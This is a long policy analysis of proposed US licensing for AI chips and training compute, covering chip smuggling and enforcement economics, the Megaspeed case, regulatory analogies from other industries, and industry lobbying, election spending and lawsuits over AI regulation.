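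Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that smugglers brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

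Prosecutors have charged people over a small part of this trade. In a June letter to Nvidia posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited two cases, one involving exports and attempted exports of $160 million in chips and the other involving $510 million in servers. The defendants in the server case include a co-founder of Supermicro. At an assumed $25,000 per H100, Epoch's median estimate comes to $16.5 billion, so the two cases cover about 4 percent of it. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* puts the Supermicro scheme at $2.5 billion, which would raise the share to 16 percent.

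These are only allegations, and a share of smuggled value isn't quite the same as the chance that a given supplier pays a fine, but both figures are well below the 35 percent in the example. The figures probably overstate the risk for a company like Nvidia, because the defendants are accused of running or helping the schemes.

BIS doesn't have the staff to raise the odds much. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the agency has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all the exports it controls. The paper also cites reporting on at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. According to Peters, BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties. He was asking for more money at the time, but the figures suggest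 that extra investigators would pay for themselves.

### Margins along the supply chain

The same order is worth very different amounts to different suppliers. This table applies the model to a $100 million sale, or a rental contract of that size, with assumed margins and a maximum fine of twice the value:

| Supplier | Margin | Chance of detection at which the fine alone deters | Future profit that must be at risk if the chance is 4 percent |
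|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | $70 million | 35 percent | $1.55 billion |
| Cloud provider | $40 million | 20 percent | $800 million |
| Server maker | $10 million | 5 percent | $50 million |
| Distributor | $7 million | 3.5 percent | None |

A chip designer is the hardest supplier to deter because it earns so much on each sale. It is also usually several sales removed from the smuggler, and each extra sale makes it harder to prove what the designer knew. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that the company's chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

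Distributors and server makers should be the easiest to deter, yet the largest recent case centers on people linked to a server maker. One reason may be that smugglers pay more than the usual margin. Another may be that the person who arranges the sale keeps a bonus or a bribe while the company pays the fine, so prison would deter that person better than a fine on the company. The model also works only for firms that can pay a fine and expect to stay in business, and many resellers are shell companies with no assets.

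Losing future business may also be less of a threat than it sounds. In her June letter, Warren complained that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner after the March indictment, and that Supermicro had told investors the partnership was growing.

A cloud provider decides again each month whether to keep serving a customer, since it can end the service whenever the customer starts to look suspicious. The authorities also get more chances to discover a prohibited customer. If they had a 4 percent chance of doing so in any quarter, they would have a 39 percent chance over three years. That would be enough to deter the provider in the table, provided the fine covered the whole contract.

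### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which began as part of a Chinese gaming business, is the best-documented case of a doubtful customer. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which relies on Bloomberg's review of trade records. At a 70 percent margin, those sales would have earned Nvidia more than $3 billion.

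Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, give the official timeline. The federal investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sale list. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did this after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. BIS agents checked Megaspeed around the same time, but BIS didn't add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months later.

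Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

The delay mattered because Nvidia's no-sale list binds only Nvidia. A supplier that refuses a suspicious customer loses the order, and the customer can try AMD or a reseller. An official listing applies to every supplier, and BIS reviews applications to supply a listed company under a presumption of denial. A listing therefore also protects a careful supplier from losing business to a less careful one.

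Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, criticized the listing because BIS had left out a footnote extending such listings to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission probably matters only for slower ones.

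Trade politics also make a penalty less likely. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by saying he was being careful not to upset China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which it went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

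An export ban on Nvidia itself would be the harshest penalty available, but also the least credible. After Huang resigned, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring him back and called his return critical to US economic security. A government that considers one executive this important is unlikely to stop the whole company from exporting.

### Why a supplier may prefer not to know

In the example, the supplier makes more money by not investigating the buyer. If it ships without asking, it earns $70 million and faces an expected fine of $20 million, for a net gain of $50 million. If it investigates and learns the truth, half the time the order is honest and it earns $70 million. The other half, it discovers smuggling. Shipping would then carry a 40 percent chance of a $200 million fine, since the authorities could prove that it knew. That expected fine of $80 million exceeds the $70 million it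 would earn, so it turns the order down and earns nothing. On average it makes $35 million, which is $15 million less than if it had not investigated, even before counting the cost of the investigation.

Export law is meant to prevent this. Under BIS guidance, as quoted in Warren's letter, a company that ships despite unexplained red flags risks being found to have had "knowledge". Deliberately avoiding bad news can also increase the penalty. But an investigator still has to show which red flags the company saw.

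Lawmakers accuse Nvidia of this kind of behavior. Representative Brian Mast described "a willful blindness" in Huang's testimony and said the company's controls resembled those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). In November 2025, five months after Teter stopped sales to Megaspeed, Huang had said publicly that there was no evidence of chip diversion. He later explained that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He couldn't recall when he learned of the no-sale listing. This shows how a warning can reach a company's lawyers without changing what its chief executive says, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia avoided the truth on purpose.

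Opioid distributors provide a longer record. Since 1971, federal rules have required drug wholesalers to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, to the Drug Enforcement Administration. McKesson, one of the three largest, paid $13.25 million in 2008 for failing to do so. Over the next five years, its Colorado warehouse filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The Justice Department fined McKesson $150 million in 2017, less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue.

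The warning signs were obvious. Congressional investigators found that wholesalers had sent 20.8 million painkillers over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of around 2,900 people. That is more than 7,000 pills per resident.

In 2022 the three largest wholesalers settled thousands of opioid lawsuits for up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to set up a clearinghouse that combines their data, so that a pharmacy can't hide a huge total by splitting its orders among them. The settlement came more than 50 years after the reporting duty began, by which time hundreds of thousands of people had died of overdoses.

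### Refusing and reporting too much

Strong penalties can lead suppliers to turn away buyers they have no particular reason to suspect. If a proper check costs $50,000 and a university's order earns the supplier only $20,000, the supplier will refuse the order. Suppliers therefore refuse small buyers more often than large ones, whose orders earn enough to justify the check.

Banks already behave this way. The Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of them had limited or refused accounts for types of customers that attract extra scrutiny under money-laundering rules. Many of those customers were ordinary businesses that handle a lot of cash.

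Banks also protect themselves by reporting too much. They and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that investigators followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. Investigators also search old reports, so some of the others may have been useful later, but officials can't read millions of reports closely.

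The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. If the fine for missing a criminal is very high and a report costs almost nothing, a bank reports everything, and the government can no longer tell which reports the bank takes seriously. He found that American data fit this pattern. His suggested remedies include lower fines and a small fee for each report.

Filing more reports doesn't guarantee that a bank is monitoring its customers, either. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving about 92 percent of its transactions by volume unmonitored for six years.

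A training license should create less of this problem if its threshold is high. A cloud provider with ten customers near $10^{26}$ FLOP can vet each one thoroughly and has no reason to refuse the university. ControlAI's proposed threshold of about 100 H100s for a compute license would recreate the banks' problem, because thousands of small customers would need checks.

### Stockpiling and moving away

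Buyers who expect a license requirement try to get their chips before it starts, and suppliers are happy to sell. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls, which came in October. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in three months early in 2025.

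The government imposed the H20 license requirement that April without a grace period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips in that quarter and couldn't deliver another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Imposing a rule suddenly limits stockpiling, but the supplier bears the loss.

Congress can't surprise anyone this way, since a bill takes months to pass in public. A domestic license that applied only to new purchases would reward every developer that bought early. Requiring existing owners to register as well would remove most of that advantage. BIS did something similar in November when it required licenses for existing rentals as well as new ones.

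Suppliers can also leave. After New York began licensing virtual-currency businesses in 2015, at least ten companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving customers in the state rather than apply. They could do so by blocking New Yorkers from a website. A data center operator would have to leave behind buildings and power connections, so it would be more likely to build its next site abroad than to move an existing one.

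The United States could apply its license to operators abroad, because it already controls exports of the chips. This works only while the chips depend on American technology. After Congress tightened export controls on satellites in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space built some without controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. Chip buyers today would find it harder to avoid American technology, although a competitive chip from Huawei would make it easier.

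### Who gets the value of a quota

If licenses limit how many chips a country or company can have, license holders can charge more for computing power. The Diffusion Rule's quota for a Tier 2 country, for example, was about 50,000 H100s. If those chips were fully rented and scarcity raised the price by 50 cents per chip-hour, the company that got the quota would earn an extra $219 million a year without having to build anything better.

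New York's taxis show how large this value can become. The city capped the number of cabs in 1937, and by 2014 a medallion, the right to operate one cab, sold for more than $1 million. The price collapsed once Uber and its rivals could carry passengers without medallions. Until then, medallion owners had a strong reason to oppose allowing more cabs, much as the owner of a licensed data center would have reason to oppose a larger quota.

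Even without a quota, a license can protect incumbents if it is slow or expensive to get. By January 2017, about 17 months after existing companies had to apply, New York had issued only three virtual-currency licenses. Applicants also needed lawyers and compliance staff before they could earn anything in the state.

The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 chip rule favors incumbents more directly. Google and Microsoft can equip data centers in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for BIS to approve each shipment. The exemption has a security reason, since BIS can punish Google more easily than a shell company. But honest local firms are delayed because of the risk that dishonest ones create, and they may lose customers while they wait.

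The government could auction quotas so that taxpayers get the extra value, or reserve part of each quota for new companies. An auction would still favor buyers with the most money. A license with no numerical limit, a fixed deadline and published criteria avoids the scarcity, but companies still bear the cost of applying.

### When the government takes a share of sales

On a $100 million order of H200s for China, the 25 percent tariff brings in $25 million, but only if officials approve the sale. If all the roughly 880,000 chips approved for China by May had sold for an assumed $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised $5.5 billion, more than 27 times BIS's budget. The money goes to the Treasury rather than BIS, so licensing officers gain nothing from approving a sale. The pressure to approve sales would come from the White House, which sets policy for the bureau and has a deficit to finance.

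Something like this happened with tobacco. In 1998 cigarette companies settled lawsuits over the costs of smoking by agreeing to pay most American states what was in effect a share of their future income. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry, asked the court to reduce the bond because they feared that a bankruptcy would stop the settlement payments.

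The tariff also changes the supplier's decision. If Nvidia can't raise its price, its margin on the $100 million sale falls from $70 million to $45 million. Smugglers pay no tariff, so it widens the gap between legal and illegal chip prices. A flat fee that covers the cost of reviewing an application, charged whether or not the license is granted, would avoid both problems.

### Strict liability, safe harbors, rewards and deposits

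Under strict liability, a supplier pays a penalty if its chips end up with a prohibited user, regardless of what it knew. BIS can already impose civil fines for many violations without proving intent, but several of its rules on end users apply only to exporters with knowledge. In the example, removing the need to prove knowledge doubles the chance of a penalty to 20 percent. Shipping without asking then earns $30 million on average, while investigating earns $35 million before the cost of the investigation, so investigating is more profitable if it costs less than $5 million.

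In the model, doubling the fine, as the bill in Congress would do, has the same effect, and so does doubling the share of smuggled orders that the authorities discover. The choice among these measures therefore depends on their side effects. Strict liability penalizes even a careful supplier that a customer has deceived, and it gives suppliers a stronger reason to refuse small or unfamiliar buyers.

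A safe harbor protects suppliers that carry out specified checks. Suppose an investigation catches four out of five smugglers. Under strict liability, a supplier that investigates earns an average of $34 million after fines for the smugglers it misses. With a safe harbor, it earns $42 million. But the supplier may look for the weakest check that qualifies, because a sham investigation that cleared every buyer would earn it the full $70 million.

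The checks therefore have to produce something an outsider can verify. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors and preapproved shipping companies, which would use digital documents and tell BIS when a consignment didn't arrive on time. BIS could then inspect the buyer promptly. Certification would also give established distributors an advantage over new ones, so the standards should be within reach of a small company.

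Rewards for informants improve the odds of discovery without adding work for honest suppliers. Under the Senate's chip-smuggling bill, an employee who exposed the $100 million order could receive between $20 million and $60 million if the government imposed the maximum fine. Research on corporate fraud suggests that rewards encourage employees to report it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees had exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways. Rewards also attract weak tips, which BIS staff must read.

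These measures do little to deter a shell company, which can close before anyone fines it. A deposit can deter one, because the authority holds the money from the start. Suppose a reseller could make $30 million by smuggling the servers in the example. If it had to leave a $30 million deposit and got the money back only after proving two years later that the chips were still where they should be, smuggling would earn it nothing, even if nobody investigated. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the deposit would cost an honest reseller $4.8 million over the two years, most of a distributor's $7 million margin. Exempting companies with a long record of successful inspections would reduce that cost but give incumbents another advantage.

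To deter large suppliers, the government needs a penalty they believe it will use. Regulators capped the size of TD Bank's American retail business as part of its 2024 settlement, and the DEA barred McKesson from shipping controlled drugs from several warehouses. Both companies stayed open but lost business they wanted. BIS could similarly stop a chip designer from selling through one distributor or in one region for a year. A ban that put $2 billion of profit at risk would deter the chip designer in the table even at a 4 percent chance of detection.

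## Who opposes licensing, why, and by what means

A company that expects a rule to cost it money can comply, cheat, or try to get the rule changed. Few companies oppose every control described so far. Nvidia fights limits on chip exports but gives away software that tracks its chips. Anthropic wants stricter chip licenses but objected when the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's own models.

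| Company | Has opposed | Has supported or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The Diffusion Rule; priority for American chip buyers; a complete ban on sales to China | Case-by-case licenses for the H200; its own tracking software |
| Microsoft | The Diffusion Rule's limits on friendly countries | Licenses for powerful models and their data centers (2023); priority for American chip buyers |
| Google | A single AI agency; California's SB 1047 | Rules made by existing agencies for their own sectors |
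| Meta | SB 1047; state AI laws generally | The voluntary accord of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | SB 1047; government approval before release (2025) | Licensing (2023); federal safety testing |
| Anthropic | The June 2026 controls on its models | Chip export licenses; California's SB 53; suspension of a model by a judge |
| xAI | A California law on disclosing training data | SB 1047, through its founder, Elon Musk |
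| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | SB 1047; most rules on how companies build models | Federal rules on harmful uses, in place of state laws |

Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all signed the September accord, which includes outside audits. The accord has no legal force, but the signatures suggest that big companies object less to audits than to needing permission.

### Nvidia and its customers

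Nvidia has mostly fought over exports, where American law already requires licenses. When the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the company called it "unprecedented and misguided". A few weeks later, Microsoft complained that the rule put friendly countries such as Poland and India in the second tier. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it.

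The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Nvidia had asked for this, but its lobbying may have made no difference. Microsoft and several foreign governments had asked for the same thing, and a new president needs little persuading to drop a rule his predecessor issued at the last minute.

Nvidia next clashed with its best customers over the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senator Jim Banks that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before sending them to China. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because it never shortchanged American customers to serve others. Microsoft supported the bill, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies buy enormous numbers of chips and compete with Alibaba for cloud customers, so the bill would have given them priority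 over a rival.

On December 3, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators in Washington. He told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he also said Nvidia couldn't keep selling degraded chips to China, because Chinese buyers wouldn't accept them.

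The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress planned to leave the chip limits out of the annual defense bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. Six senators from both parties responded the next day with a bill that would deny licenses for better chips for at least 30 months (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025).

Huang's meetings that day probably came too late to cause the decision. There is better evidence that Nvidia's wider campaign influenced it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia led the lobbying effort to strip out the GAIN AI Act and that the White House backed it. This is the clearest case of a company's lobbying changing a federal AI bill, though nobody can say whether Nvidia would have succeeded without the White House. The victory was also incomplete, because the H200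 rule that followed a month later still protected the American supply, in a milder form than Banks had wanted.

Banks brought this up when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Huang had just said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill to that effect. Huang said he didn't know the bill's details and didn't remember calling it detrimental to the United States, as he had a year earlier.

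Banks's $5 million figure probably includes lobbying on other issues. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's federal lobbying spending for all of 2025 at $6 million, up from $640,000 in 2024, and Nvidia was also dealing with the Diffusion Rule and the H20 license that year.

Huang's tone at the hearing had changed more than his position. KIOS reports that he told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes his promise to obey whatever policy the government chose. That promise does not prevent Nvidia from lobbying for weaker rules, and Huang still argued against banning all sales to China.

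This time Nvidia appears to have lost. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House, which had helped Nvidia in 2025, added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act but hadn't endorsed the bill by early November. Eastland reports that the three chip bills then went through the negotiations with few changes.

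The main concession went to the makers of chipmaking equipment. An earlier text would have barred companies like ASML from servicing certain machines in China. The final text replaces that ban with a more lenient requirement that they get a US license.

### How the developers changed their minds

Some powerful AI companies supported licensing in 2023. Sam Altman endorsed it in his testimony for OpenAI, and Microsoft published a plan that May to license both highly capable models and the data centers that train them. Google disagreed, telling the Commerce Department in June that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central body, because banking and health care raise different problems.

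The alliance had already ended when California tried to pass a binding law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million to train. It didn't require a license, but before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

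OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the California bill, while Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so relocating would not exempt them.

Anthropic took a middle position, and its detailed lobbying helped change the bill. In a July letter, it asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to take enforcement action before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener amended the bill to drop the agency and narrow the enforcement powers, and said he had taken Anthropic's suggestions into account. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

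Other opponents campaigned in public. A letter organized by Y Combinator, which funds startups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. The early text required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake wouldn't have counted. Wiener removed that penalty too.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it covered only the largest models, although small ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Opponents had made similar arguments, and several prominent California Democrats in Congress had also urged a veto. The industry plausibly influenced him, but he may have reached the objection to size thresholds on his own. The small reasoning models that followed showed that this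 objection was a serious one. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

By then OpenAI's position had changed considerably. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had wanted a license only for models above a high threshold of capability, so the two positions aren't strictly contradictory, but his emphasis had shifted from the danger of the models to the danger of falling behind China.

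The industry's main goal in 2025 was to stop states from regulating AI. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pressed for the ban, the Financial Times reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt at a ban, through the defense bill, failed in December. Trump then used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

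The argument changed again in June 2026, when the companies learned that they could face licensing even without a licensing law. Anthropic asked for a statutory process and drafted its own bill, and OpenAI objected to informal approval becoming permanent. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbying filings for the following quarter list cybersecurity evaluations of its best models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. These are requests for predictable rules that the companies help write.

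### The case against a "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X in August 2026 that any agency for AI would be a "DMV", the office where Americans queue for driver's licenses. He predicted long waits for testing and approval. "DMV" is the opposition's best-known phrase. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that followed.

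#### Protection for the companies already on top

Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which here means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic and a few others can easily follow. The accusation has some merit because applying for a license costs about the same for large and small companies, officials learn what "safe" means from the companies they already supervise, and a newcomer can't earn anything while it waits for a license.

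Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones by exempting companies with low revenue, cheap training runs or less capable models. Kahn adds that regulation hasn't ended competition among restaurants, with more than 3,000 in San Francisco, or made driver's licenses unpopular.

The restaurant comparison is weak because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei's answer is better, but it depends on keeping the exemptions up to date. If an application costs $5 million in tests and lawyers, it adds 4 percent to the cost of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run priced at $125 million, which would hardly stop anyone who could afford the chips. If the same run costs $20 million in 2030 and the threshold hasn't moved, the application adds 25 percent, and the license becomes a real barrier to competition.

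The companies' behavior only partly fits the theory. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing when they were ahead, as Sacks would expect. But Google and Meta fought SB 1047, even though they could have afforded to comply more easily than any startup. They may prefer no rule to one that hurts their rivals more than it hurts them.

#### The race with China

The argument about China is mostly about delay. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, a 180-day wait for a license would let rivals abroad start with twice the compute, while a 30-day wait would give them only about 12 percent more. Sacks says China won't adopt the same constraints.

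That is only partly true. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. But these checks mostly concern political content and apply to services, not training, so a Chinese laboratory could start a large run while an American one waited for approval. Kahn points out that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. He also mentions exempting models built for national security, though he thinks that is probably a bad idea. A short deadline for licensing decisions would answer more of the objection than either point, and chip controls would slow Chinese training directly.

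Huang argues against those controls on the grounds that American sales make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, as the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Amodei, by contrast, argued in January that sales would help China's chip industry. Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) also defended the controls as important to America's lead.

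Nvidia's own filings complicate Huang's argument. In August the company told investors that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products, which the US government was by then willing to license. If China turns down the chips to protect its own manufacturers, allowing more sales won't create much dependence. But Chinese chipmakers have raised money easily under the American controls. Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) in December 2025, and its shares rose fivefold on the first day of trading. Huang may be right that the controls speed up China's chip industry, even if lifting them would no longer slow it.

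#### Open models

Once a developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, it can't monitor or recall the copies. A license that requires it to do either therefore effectively bans open release. Universities and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt, and many would probably turn to Chinese ones. This concern was a large part of the opposition to SB 1047, even after Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled.

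Sacks argues that AI is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers that open models only partly prevent concentration, since running them still takes a lot of computing power. He says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but doesn't say what those rules would be. A license limited to training could leave publication unrestricted, but it would then do little about a developer that trains a model safely and then posts it online.

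#### Politics and expertise

A government that can refuse licenses can also use them to reward friends, and opponents can now point to real events. The administration shut down one company's models in June while leaving comparable ones alone, and the Treasury secretary called the H20 license a negotiating chip. Huang also told House members in December that the White House had asked Nvidia for a donation to Trump's new ballroom, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The reported sum was $25 million. Nothing public shows that the donation affected a license, but a company with applications pending at the Commerce Department has to wonder whether refusing to donate would hurt its chances.

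Supporters of a statute reply that these things happened without one, and that published criteria, deadlines and appeals would leave officials less room for favors. This is convincing only if the statute contains those safeguards. The existing licensing statute for chip exports exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review.

Opponents also doubt that officials could judge a frontier model. The companies have most of the expertise and pay far more than the government does, so a regulator would either rely on the companies' own tests or refuse to license models it didn't understand. Possible remedies include hiring outside verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and starting with conditions that ordinary inspectors can check, such as how well a developer guards its model weights.

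The June episode strengthens the case for a capable office. Officials acted on a jailbreak, though Anthropic says eight other models did the same thing without one. Good testers inside the government could have checked that claim before officials sent the letter, and refusing to fund those testers wouldn't have stopped the government from making a decision.

### Lobbying

*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) counts $20 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. Much of this lobbying concerned subjects other than AI safety.

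Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying in the same quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, gives a higher total of about $7.5 million for the three. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a different accounting method. By POGO's count, the three companies' spending rose 61 percent in a year and has totaled about $37 million since the start of 2024.

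These sums are tiny for Nvidia. The $6 million it spent on lobbying in 2025 was about 0.13 percent of the $4.5 billion charge it took when the government restricted the H20. If lobbying had even a 1 percent chance of preventing another loss of that size, it would be worth $45 million to the company.

Anthropic's lobbying filings show that it spent almost as much as Nvidia and lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose aims it supports. The filings therefore don't support the statement to POGO by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying reports list subjects and a total, but not how much a company spent on each bill or which side it took, so nobody can use them to calculate how much the industry spends on opposing licenses.

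### The midterm elections

Election spending was larger and more evenly split between the two sides. Leading the Future is a network of political committees whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When it announced its first advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) called for a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice means light federal rules in place of state ones. Two former members of Congress founded its main rival, Public First, to support stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

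NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races, with two still uncalled at the time, and Public First won 59 percent. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its most prominent success and its most expensive failure do not suggest that the bigger budget decides a race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Darline Graham, a Republican whom Leading the Future backed, lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

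Winning candidates don't always do what their donors hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

The donors also had other priorities. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Only part of this money went to Leading the Future. Meta formed a separate committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to resist state AI rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

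Voters were moving the other way, and two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, stopped giving in October. The effect of public pressure in these two cases is easier to trace than the money's effect on Congress.

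On November 19, 16 days after the election, Representative Lori Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act. In place of the June package's three-year ban on state rules, it would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one, Kasanmascheff reports. The timing suggests that the election led to the change, but Trahan may have wanted this version from the start. She is a Democrat, and with her party about to take over the House, she no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans.

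Opponents of licensing still have the easier task because they only need to block a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. With 56 seats, the Democrats would have to keep all their own members, win over four Republicans and then get the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same calculation after the election and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

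### Lawsuits

Opponents can also challenge a licensing law in court after it passes. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. A developer could make similar claims against a licensing law that required it to hand over training plans.

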